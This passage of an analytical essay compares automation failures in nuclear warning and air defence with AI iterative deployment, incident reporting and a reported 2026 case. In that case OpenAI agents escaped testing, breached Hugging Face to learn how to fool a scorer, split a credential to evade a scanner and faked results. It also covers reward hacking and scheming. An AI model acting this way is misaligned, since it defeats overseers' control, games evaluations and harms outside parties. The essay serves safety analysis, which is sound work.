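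The computer may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, crew members who asked about the old number would have received correct information about a different aircraft that really was descending. Someone may instead have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude. Each explanation would help explain the crew's mistake, but there isn't enough evidence to tell which is right.

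### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews had the opposite problem, because their system misidentified friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Three of the Patriots' 12 engagements in the war involved friendly aircraft.

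The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Patriot crews were fairly inexperienced and relied too much on the system's output. But the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was unreliable, so even a more sceptical crew would have had little other information to use. Testing had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars, but nobody had corrected this fault or taught operators about it.

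The loss of the F/A-18 may have had a different cause. When Patriot radars positioned close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the track of a nonexistent ballistic missile. Adding a radar as a check could therefore help create the false alarm.

A Patriot system had also failed to stop a real attack in 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error had grown while the Patriot's computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

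### Better crews or better software

Scharre used the Patriot shootdowns as an example of normal accidents in military systems, but for Aegis he emphasised the retraining after the Vincennes disaster. According to AIhub, the Navy adopted many practices of high-reliability organisations in that retraining. The contrast suggests that good training can help a crew supervise a highly automated weapon, but it does not prove this, because the two systems also differed in their equipment and tasks.

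Ding thinks both accident theories start too late. Military contractors have usually written a full list of requirements, then designed, built and tested the software, an approach called the waterfall model. Operators try the product near the end, when major changes are difficult and expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis requirements in one meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never RCA.

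Ding finds the same problem in the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's touch-screen steering was confusing, and the captain was used to running it in a backup mode without some of its safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. Ding contrasts this with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when an Air Force software team that worked closely with users repaired an overloaded flight-planning program within 12 hours.

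This explanation is convincing for the Patriot, because people knew of several faults before the war. Jaffe's warning also supports it, though his account comes from a much later interview. Ding has less evidence that better training would not have improved the crews' performance, and the Kabul operation lasted only 17 days. He accepts that frequent software updates may not suit nuclear command. Operators of a nuclear warning system could tell designers that a display was confusing, but consultation would not give them experience of a real attack.

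### AI in nuclear warning and promises of human control

A learned system might compare sensor reports faster than officers can and find inconsistencies they would miss. But Parnas's objection to missile-defence software would apply to it, because nobody could test it on a real attack.

There is little public evidence about how militaries use AI in warning systems. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, imagine a technician at a modernised American warning centre in 2028 who has already experienced several false alarms. They worry that machine learning might enter such systems while the United States keeps the option of firing before an attack lands. Hayes (2026), in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, summarises American procedures for avoiding and managing warning errors, and suggests that nuclear-armed states should at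 least share such procedures with each other.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use them. Only the 2022 commitment also covers the information that leaders receive, and neither commitment sets a minimum time for people to check that information. A president could therefore approve a launch within two minutes, based on a computer's report that nobody had time to question, without breaking the 2024 promise.

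### When a human check helps

The cases differ in what people could compare with the machine's report and how long they had to do it.

| Case | Time to judge | What people could use as a check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD's failed chip, 1980 | Minutes | Direct data from the sensors | Officers rejected the false warning |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | His expectation that a real attack would be much larger | He rejected the false warning |
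| Vincennes, 1988 | About four minutes | Accurate altitude data, but no indicator of climb or descent | The crew misread the situation and fired |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | Unreliable equipment for recognising friendly aircraft | The crew accepted the system's mistake |

A human check is useful when people have evidence from outside the faulty source, can understand it, and have time to use it. They must also be able to reject an alarm without making disaster likely if it is real. The Patriot crew could not assume that waiting was safe, because a real missile might have killed them. Nuclear-armed states have more choice. Kimball argues that enough American and Russian weapons would survive even a massive attack to retaliate afterwards. If he is right, leaders can wait for better evidence without losing the ability to retaliate.

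Human review of an alarm provides no real protection when the reviewer has the authority to reject it but no good grounds for doing so. Militaries could test for this by inserting false alarms into exercises and counting how many each crew rejects. A crew that approves every alarm provides no safeguard, while one that rejects 90 percent of the false ones does, provided that it also recognises simulated attacks. The exercises would need to run on computers separate from the live warning system, to avoid another false warning like NORAD's in November 1979.

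## Whether near-misses teach enough to support learning by trial

AI companies learn a good deal from mistakes that appear only in real use. OpenAI has a policy of iterative deployment, releasing AI systems in steps and using the problems found at each step to make the next one safer. Critics object that some disasters would leave nobody able to take the next step. The dispute is about how much people can learn from lesser failures and near-misses, which nuclear forces have had for decades.

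### The case for learning in steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden jump. Developers who expect such a jump can only practise for it, so OpenAI treated its early systems with more caution than they seemed to need, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

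OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example. The company allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model got round restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can stop it. When the company replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

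In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued for studying systems in steps. It wrote that safety methods are hard to plan in advance and that researchers have to develop them by experimenting on large models. This requires somebody to build such models, though not necessarily to sell them.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), had taken the opposite position on the worst cases. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He wrote that with such a risk "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger, act beforehand and accept the sacrifices involved.

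Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's statement for a different reason. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought it inclined OpenAI to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the document strong given its assumptions but firmly disagreed with several of them.

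OpenAI concedes part of this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems" and saying it may restrict a dangerous model to trusted users or a secure setting. Bostrom is right, almost by definition, that people cannot learn from the catastrophe itself, but they might still learn from smaller failures how to prevent it. This can work only if six conditions hold.

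1. Smaller failures of the same kind happen before the catastrophic one.
2. Somebody notices them.
3. Those who notice them tell people who can act.
4. Those people read them as warnings.
5. The repair also prevents the next failure, which will be slightly different.
6. Learning keeps pace with changes in the technology.

All six conditions are hard to meet together. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about half the time.

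### Whether smaller failures come first

The American warning system produced small failures before larger ones. NORAD's faulty chip caused a minor false alarm six days before it caused the first serious one, in June 1980. But no false alarm included the last step towards an accidental war, in which a leader decides to fire during a crisis. Near-misses therefore helped engineers understand computers and radars but provided almost no evidence of how a president would behave.

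Ordinary faults in AI systems easily meet the first condition, because a chatbot that gives bad advice usually does so many times before anyone is badly hurt. Evasion of safeguards can also appear early. OpenAI's long-running model once split a password-like credential in two so that a scanner would not recognise it, and said, both to the user and in its own reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. This small failure is useful evidence because the same kind of failure could be serious in a more powerful system.

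The example cannot show that all such failures will be visible. A scheming system might avoid small misbehaviour until it expected to succeed, so the record would contain only the systems that did not hide. The first condition is therefore least certain for the kind of AI risk that worries Bostrom most.

### Noticing and reporting

Some faults in the nuclear system went unnoticed until they caused an alarm, such as the routing of all SAC's supposedly separate lines through a single relay station. Maas warned that near-misses involving AI might be even harder to recognise. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

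People can also avoid noticing what they would rather not know. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formally correct procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They fear the same in AI companies, which may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

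Secrecy did more to hinder learning from nuclear near-misses. In 1987, four years after Petrov's false alarm, Borning wrote that he could find nothing on Soviet false alarms. Neither the Americans nor researchers estimating how often such alarms occurred could learn from the Petrov incident.

Commercial aviation has handled reporting better than most industries. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs with money from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report anything they think was dangerous, and NASA's staff remove the names of people and airlines. A pilot who reports a possible violation gets limited immunity, so the FAA may still take action but will not suspend the pilot's licence. Retired pilots and controllers read the reports, call the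 people who sent them if they need more detail, and search the database for similar cases.

ASRS's separation from the regulator matters because, under the FAA's own system for reporting near collisions, the agency could punish a pilot on the basis of the pilot's own report. Immunity is not the only reason people write to ASRS, though. Tamuz found that some pilots described dangerous events in which they had broken no rule and had nothing to gain by reporting.

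ASRS has failed too. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed following distance. The reports did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents. ASRS itself can only recommend changes. Dangers can also be defined away, as Tamuz puts it. Controllers did not report a near-miss over New York's La Guardia airport because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error.

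Governments have started to require reports about AI. The most relevant laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

| Scheme | Who reports, and when | Whether it covers near-misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individual aviation staff, voluntarily | Yes, and it excludes accidents | In use since the 1970s |
| California | Developers of the largest models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | In force since January 2026 |
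| New York | Large developers, within 72 hours | Largely as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, without undue delay | No, because a "serious incident" requires harm | Applies since August 2025 |

The date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU has also postponed its main requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027 or later, according to The National Law Review (2026).

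California's clause on deception comes closer to aviation practice than anything else in these laws. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. But the developer decides whether the risk is materially greater, so a company could decide that a near-miss doesn't count as one, as the controllers did.

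The laws also require companies to report, while ASRS relies on individuals who were present and offers them something in return. A company that reports a near-miss gains little and may attract an investigation. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends compulsory reporting only for narrowly defined severe events, with a voluntary channel for the rest, because a very broad duty might discourage people or flood the system with poor reports. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which records a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, proposes much the same division and puts near-misses in the voluntary channel. It adds that AI incidents still come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

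A voluntary channel is a sensible start, but it would need the features that made ASRS work: an independent body to receive the reports, real protection for the person reporting, and analysts who know the technology. The Boeing 757 case also suggests that regulators should be required to answer the analysts' warnings.

### Why a near-miss can make people bolder

A near-miss can reasonably be read as evidence of danger, because something went wrong, or of safety, because nothing terrible happened. March, Sproull and Tamuz pointed out in *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991), the standard work on how organisations learn from rare events, that a pilot who avoids a collision has shown both that the danger is real and that pilots can avoid it.

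Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat a near-miss as a success or a failure. In their first study, students and NASA staff and contractors judged the manager of a space project. Everyone read about similar decisions, but in different versions the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance. People rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed. Because the decisions were equally poor in each case, the differences in ratings reflected luck.

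In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley put people in charge of a simulated Mars rover. According to *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, participants learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 percent likely and that such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. They could drive on or wait. One group also read a paragraph saying that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75 percent of that group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the other.

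People in both groups said they accepted that each storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Knowing about earlier escapes had made people more comfortable with that risk without changing their estimate of it. Some of the difference between the groups could have been rational if three escapes had made people doubt the figure, because a rover facing that risk would get through three storms only about 22 percent of the time.

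The effect of a near-miss depends on how people describe it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when a near-miss looked like a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when it looked like one that almost happened. Their examples included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. By this account, Brown's memorandum calling the 1979 alarm reassuring would have encouraged less caution than GAO's phrase "uncomfortably close", though both described alarms that ended harmlessly.

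These experiments used imaginary decisions, so they do not show how large the effect is in a missile-warning centre or an AI company. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) reports that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights, and that very few of these errors lead to an accident. It describes a study of real airlines, led by Peter Madsen, with results similar to those of the experiments. American airlines became safer after accidents and after near-misses whose danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning. Airlines miss these signals despite decades of practice and a reporting system, so a younger industry will probably miss more.

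### What a few events can show

The simplest evidence about accidental nuclear war is that none happened between 1945 and 2026. If the yearly risk, p, were constant and each year were independent, the chance of 81 years without such a war would be (1 − p)<sup>81</sup>. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3.6 percent, which is therefore the upper limit on the yearly risk at 95 percent confidence. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3.7 percent.

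That is a weak limit. A risk of 3.6 percent a year would make an accidental war more likely than not within 19 years, while a risk of 0.1 percent would easily fit the same record. The calculation is also generous in the years it counts, since the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapon until 1949 and large automatic warning systems date from about 1960. Counting only from 1960 raises the limit to about 4.4 percent. The risk was not constant either, since a few weeks in 1962 were probably more dangerous than most whole years.

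Near-misses seem to offer more data. For example, five serious false alarms, in October 1962, November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995, did not lead to war. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would estimate how often such alarms lead to war using a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century.

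Chance that the next one leads to war = (wars so far + 1) ÷ (alarms so far + 2) = 1 ÷ 7

Most of the one-in-seven estimate comes from the starting assumption. A person who began with a much firmer belief, equivalent to having already seen 98 harmless alarms and no war, would put the chance that the next alarm leads to war at 1 in 105. Five events barely change that person's estimate. The rule also assigns the same chance of war to a failed chip in peacetime and a radar error during the Cuban missile crisis.

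The yearly risk of war is the number of near-misses a year multiplied by the chance that each leads to war. Near-misses are good evidence of their own frequency but poor evidence of how likely each is to lead to war. AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, makes this point in a column on interpreting near-misses. When nobody knows how many near-misses occur for each accident, every further near-miss without an accident is also evidence that the number is high. AIHA warns against believing either that an accident is now "overdue" or that near-misses will continue to end without one.

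Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved a more general limit. No method can estimate the total probability of the outcomes not yet seen in a sample to a given relative accuracy for every possible source of data. For instance, two systems might have behaved identically so far, while one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a new kind of failure and the other 1 in 100 million. A thousand trials would almost certainly look the same for both. Telling them apart requires assumptions about how the systems work that the counts alone cannot provide.

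This is why people who study rare events do more than count them. March and colleagues describe two ways to learn from such events: examining what happened in much greater detail and imagining what might have happened instead. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) similarly advises airlines to treat an unusual event as a detailed story rather than a single data point. The June 1980 alarm counts as one event in Laplace's rule, but close examination revealed separate weaknesses in NORAD's messages, its displays and SAC's standing instructions. Wright's question about a real Soviet test launch during a false alarm is an example of imagining what might have happened.

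Stories have their own weakness, because an organisation can agree on an interpretation of history without interpreting it correctly. March and colleagues draw this distinction. Officials readily agreed that a 46-cent chip had caused the 1980 alarms, which was probably true but less useful than anything else they could have learned from them.

### What survivors cannot see

People can study a catastrophe only if someone survives it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this selection effect can lead people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have killed them.

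In a thought experiment with 1,000 worlds, any nuclear war kills everyone in the world where it occurs. Half the worlds have a 0.1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war, and the other half have a 3 percent risk. After 81 years, about 461 of the safer worlds and 42 of the more dangerous ones still have people, all of whom see a record without nuclear war. One survivor may reason that anyone able to look would see no war, so the record is no evidence and the odds of living in a safer world remain even. Another may reason that 92 percent of surviving worlds are the safer kind, so the record is strong evidence of safety. Philosophers disagree about which survivor is right.

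The disagreement matters less for nuclear war than this example implies. An accidental war would probably have left many survivors to record it, so the 81 years without one are real evidence, though weak. The disagreement matters much more for disasters that would leave no survivors, where a clean record may deserve very little weight.

### Luck or working safeguards

Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, thinks the nuclear record is good evidence of safety. In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) he reviewed 37 episodes (25 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents) and concluded that the danger had been much smaller than people often claim. He credited prudent leaders and effective systems for guarding the weapons.

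In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues instead that officials and scholars are too confident that people can control nuclear crises, because they leave luck out of their explanations. He calls an outcome lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control, or if it was good even though control had failed.

We can decide between Tertrais and Pelopidas on each episode by asking what stopped it and what else would have stopped it. In November 1979, officers checked the warning against independent sensors, and if they had been slower, someone would still have had to persuade higher officers and the president, so Tertrais is right about that case. Pelopidas is right about Vandenberg's test missile launch in October 1962, because no American safeguard operated and the outcome depended on what Soviet observers happened to see and conclude. Neither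 can settle the question for the whole record by counting cases, because some episodes are surely still secret, in Russia and elsewhere.

Even a long list of successes supporting Tertrais's view would mostly concern peacetime warnings. It would be a poor guide to how safeguards perform in a crisis, because the record contains few crises and several of the worst failures occurred during them. The safeguards appear to have worked well in calm conditions, but nobody knows how much they helped prevent nuclear war in October 1962.

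### Whether repairs last

Sagan found that nuclear organisations repaired the particular fault but often missed the wider one. After the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD built a separate test facility, which removed the cause of that alarm but could not prevent another the following June, when a chip failed.

AI developers are better placed in one respect, since they can rerun a task with new safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on tests based on real incidents also made it behave better in actual use. The model tended to forget instructions during very long tasks, and training it to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. That repair looks likely to help with cases nobody has seen yet, whereas a test for the split credential may catch only that trick. The evidence is the company's own, covers a few weeks of limited use, and comes from replays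 that, as the company notes, do not always lead the model to attempt the same misbehaviour.

The last condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Downer (2016) argues that calculations of extremely high reliability can be accurate for aircraft, but that doubts about them are justified for nuclear reactors. Aircraft designs change little, whereas AI models change quickly, and developers most want the changes that make models more capable.

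The risk depends heavily on whether understanding keeps pace with ability. Suppose the first of ten releases carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible disaster. If the lessons from each release halve the risk of the next, the chance of disaster over all ten is about 0.2 percent. If the lessons only offset the growth in ability, so that the risk stays level, it is about 1 percent. If ability grows faster than understanding and the risk doubles each time, it is about 72 percent. The first few releases would probably go well in all three cases, so developers could not tell from the early record which case they were in.

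### Which risks this approach can handle

Iterative deployment suits failures that are frequent, visible and limited in the damage they do. These include wrong answers, privacy leaks, most misuse by individuals and much of the clumsy rule-breaking that OpenAI describes. Waiting until developers can foresee every such failure would be a mistake, because real use exposes problems that no designer would have imagined, as Borning and Parnas both argued about other software.

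Learning by trial can also help with rare and serious failures if developers keep the trials small. OpenAI's model did limited harm partly because few people were using it and someone was watching it. Learning this way depends on containment, which developers need good reason to trust before the trial begins. Small trials also need a reporting system that covers near-misses, since a single company will see few examples of any rare failure.

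Learning by trial does not work for two kinds of risk. One is an irreversible failure that has no smaller version to learn from. The other is a system that behaves well until misbehaviour would succeed, so that more trials reassure developers without giving them much evidence. In both cases Bostrom's argument holds, and developers would need grounds for confidence before the first attempt. His example is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. No near-miss could have shown whether it would, so physicists had to work it out from theory beforehand. AI developers do not yet have a theory that would let them do the same.

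## What the 2026 agent incidents show about the rival explanations

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first treated this mainly as a security failure. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that OpenAI later concluded the agents had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The case therefore tests how much organisational accident theory can explain, and how much depends on what the agents were trying to do.

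### From missing files to a break-in

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the attack to training runs in May. Some agents' tasks depended on online files they could not open, so the agents tried to reach the internet through a shared store of software packages, one of the few tools they had. By late June, agents were using the same store while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model finds and exploits software flaws.

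| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 May | Tried to reach the internet through the store, then left notes there asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI had set impossible tasks by mistake |
| 26 May | Reached the internet, and created a repository on Hugging Face with account tokens that users had exposed online | Around this time an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
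| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found the administrator access, rebuilt the store, blocked the known route and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Found another route to the internet, set up a new message board and collected 14 Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI's report lists no alert |
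| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
| 16–21 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the days of the attack in more detail. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at difficult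 work. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

### Why the agents attacked

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way.

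Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

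METR concluded that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the others to cheat. Earlier accounts described the motive differently. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the answers and may not even have considered this cheating. METR's conclusion deserves more weight because its investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

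The investigation had serious limits. The records were so long that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack and often made mistakes in the analysis. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove confidential text. METR reported that the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted.

### Two readings of the same facts

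An accident theorist would start with the safeguards. OpenAI gave the agents a flawed test and a store that did not keep its users apart. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. It used its programs for monitoring the agents' written reasoning mostly on internal coding work, not on research like this. People noticed trouble in May and June, yet the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the message board in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasised that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

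Hopkins's explanation, ordinary management failure, fits the attack better than Perrow's theory of normal accidents. OpenAI's description of the attack as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" sounds like a normal accident, but impossible tasks, persistent agents and a shared store had already occurred together in May and June.

The agents were also tightly coupled to the systems they could reach. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to controlling parts of several clusters. OpenAI's next alert came almost eight days after they first ran code on that machine.

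This account does not explain what happened after OpenAI repaired the store. Within two days of the rebuild, agents had reached the internet by a different route. Accident theory usually assumes that a hazard, such as a stuck valve, does not respond to safeguards, but this hazard did.

| Fact | As an organisational accident | As misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No model had solved 22 percent of the tasks | A flawed test gave agents a reason to look for other routes | Does not explain why OpenAI used such tasks |
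| On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June | A failure to act on a warning | Left unexplained |
| Agents found a new route after the repair | Explains why a route still existed, but not why agents looked for it | The agents still had the same aim |
| Agents joined an attack that they knew was out of bounds | Left unexplained | The aim outweighed the limits they had been given |
| Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others | Left unexplained | Fits an aim of helping other agents better than an aim of scoring well |

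The evidence supports the misaligned reading up to a point, because the agents competently pursued something their developers did not intend. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them joined the attack. Agents had also inserted false results into about 7 percent of the records METR examined, to test ways of fooling the scorer.

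The evidence for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well to protect a hidden aim, is much weaker. The agents described their cheating openly in their reasoning, and METR found that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. They had also misbehaved in small ways for two months, although a schemer would have had reason to hide such behaviour. They resemble Carlsmith's engineer who wants good performance reviews for their own sake, except that some agents gave up their chances to help the group. METR did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

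OpenAI's findings about training connect the two readings, because an organisational lapse helped to teach the behaviour that later defeated the company's safeguards. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and agents sometimes earned rewards by getting round restrictions. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing it, found a way to the original, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one of the model's training runs.

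The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, cites the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They pointed out that an agent unable to solve a task failed whether it admitted that it couldn't or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat.

### Other escapes

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests that people had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The faulty configuration explains how the models could reach real targets. If the models believed they were attacking a simulation, they were following the test instructions,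 so their behaviour was also misaligned only if they realised the targets were real and continued.

The Decoder, citing METR, wrote that Anthropic had also reported agents that escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks. This behaviour is closer to the OpenAI case, and a misconfiguration explains less of it.

OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, after strengthening its controls. An agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. In November California's attorney general sued the company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. The complaint also alleges incidents on Australian government websites. No court has tested these allegations.

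### Whether one change would have been enough

Complete isolation would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI already believed it had isolated the agents. They got out through previously unknown flaws in the store's software, and the September escape shows that the next barriers had gaps too. Isolation would also have left the agents' aim unchanged, and they could still have tampered with the scoring inside the test environment.

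A model that reported that its task was impossible and then stopped would not have attacked anyone, however weak the barriers. The closest evidence about such a model comes from experiments that OpenAI ran after the incident. OpenAI found that giving the models the instructions and surrounding software used in its products could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that the behaviour depended heavily on circumstances and was not a fixed aim.

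Even a hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of starting an attack may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance, so that about 200 would start one. If the chance fell to 1 in 10,000, there would still be about an 86 percent chance that at least one agent would start an attack. In July a few agents found the way in, and hundreds then followed.

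Removing the impossible tasks might have been the easiest precaution, because much of the agents' discussion was about them. It would not have been reliable, since developers cannot always tell beforehand which tasks are impossible.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the people who received one let the run continue. Either full isolation or a model that respected its limits could have prevented this attack, but OpenAI had neither and had no reliable way to check whether it had them.

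### Normalisation of deviance

In her 1996 study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed an explanation for why capable people let warnings pass. Engineers had found erosion in the booster's rubber seals after earlier flights, but because the shuttles kept coming back, the organisation gradually began to treat the erosion as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Vaughan argued that people following ordinary procedures had sincerely believed the launch was safe, and she did not think anyone had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

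*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) identifies four mechanisms in the Challenger launch, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and argues that AI companies show all four. The last column of the table below compares these mechanisms with what OpenAI and METR reported.

| Mechanism | How it works | Evidence from OpenAI's incident |
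|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety checks come to look like obstacles to the schedule | OpenAI restarted tests two days after finding the administrator access, but has not said that its schedule was the reason |
| False assurance from prior success | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Earlier escapes had done little visible harm, but nothing shows that this influenced the staff |
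| Structural secrecy | Division of labour keeps information from those who need it | One team saw agents' messages in May, while leaders did not recognise the message board in July |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Overseers grow too close to the people they oversee | OpenAI configured, ran and monitored the tests itself, so there was little outside oversight to erode |

Structural secrecy has the best support. The closest parallel to the eroded seals is reward hacking, which OpenAI describes as a long-standing problem that affects all current leading models. OpenAI had tried to correct each case, but it kept training and testing models that it knew would sometimes cheat. The decision of 27 June also looks like normalised deviance, although one decision without recorded reasons cannot show a gradual change in standards.

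Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They chose three disasters that investigators had studied exhaustively, so their cases cannot show how often the same mechanisms end harmlessly. Under the test they propose, a company that is learning should change its rules when it gets new information about safety, whereas one that is normalising deviance should loosen them in response to competition.

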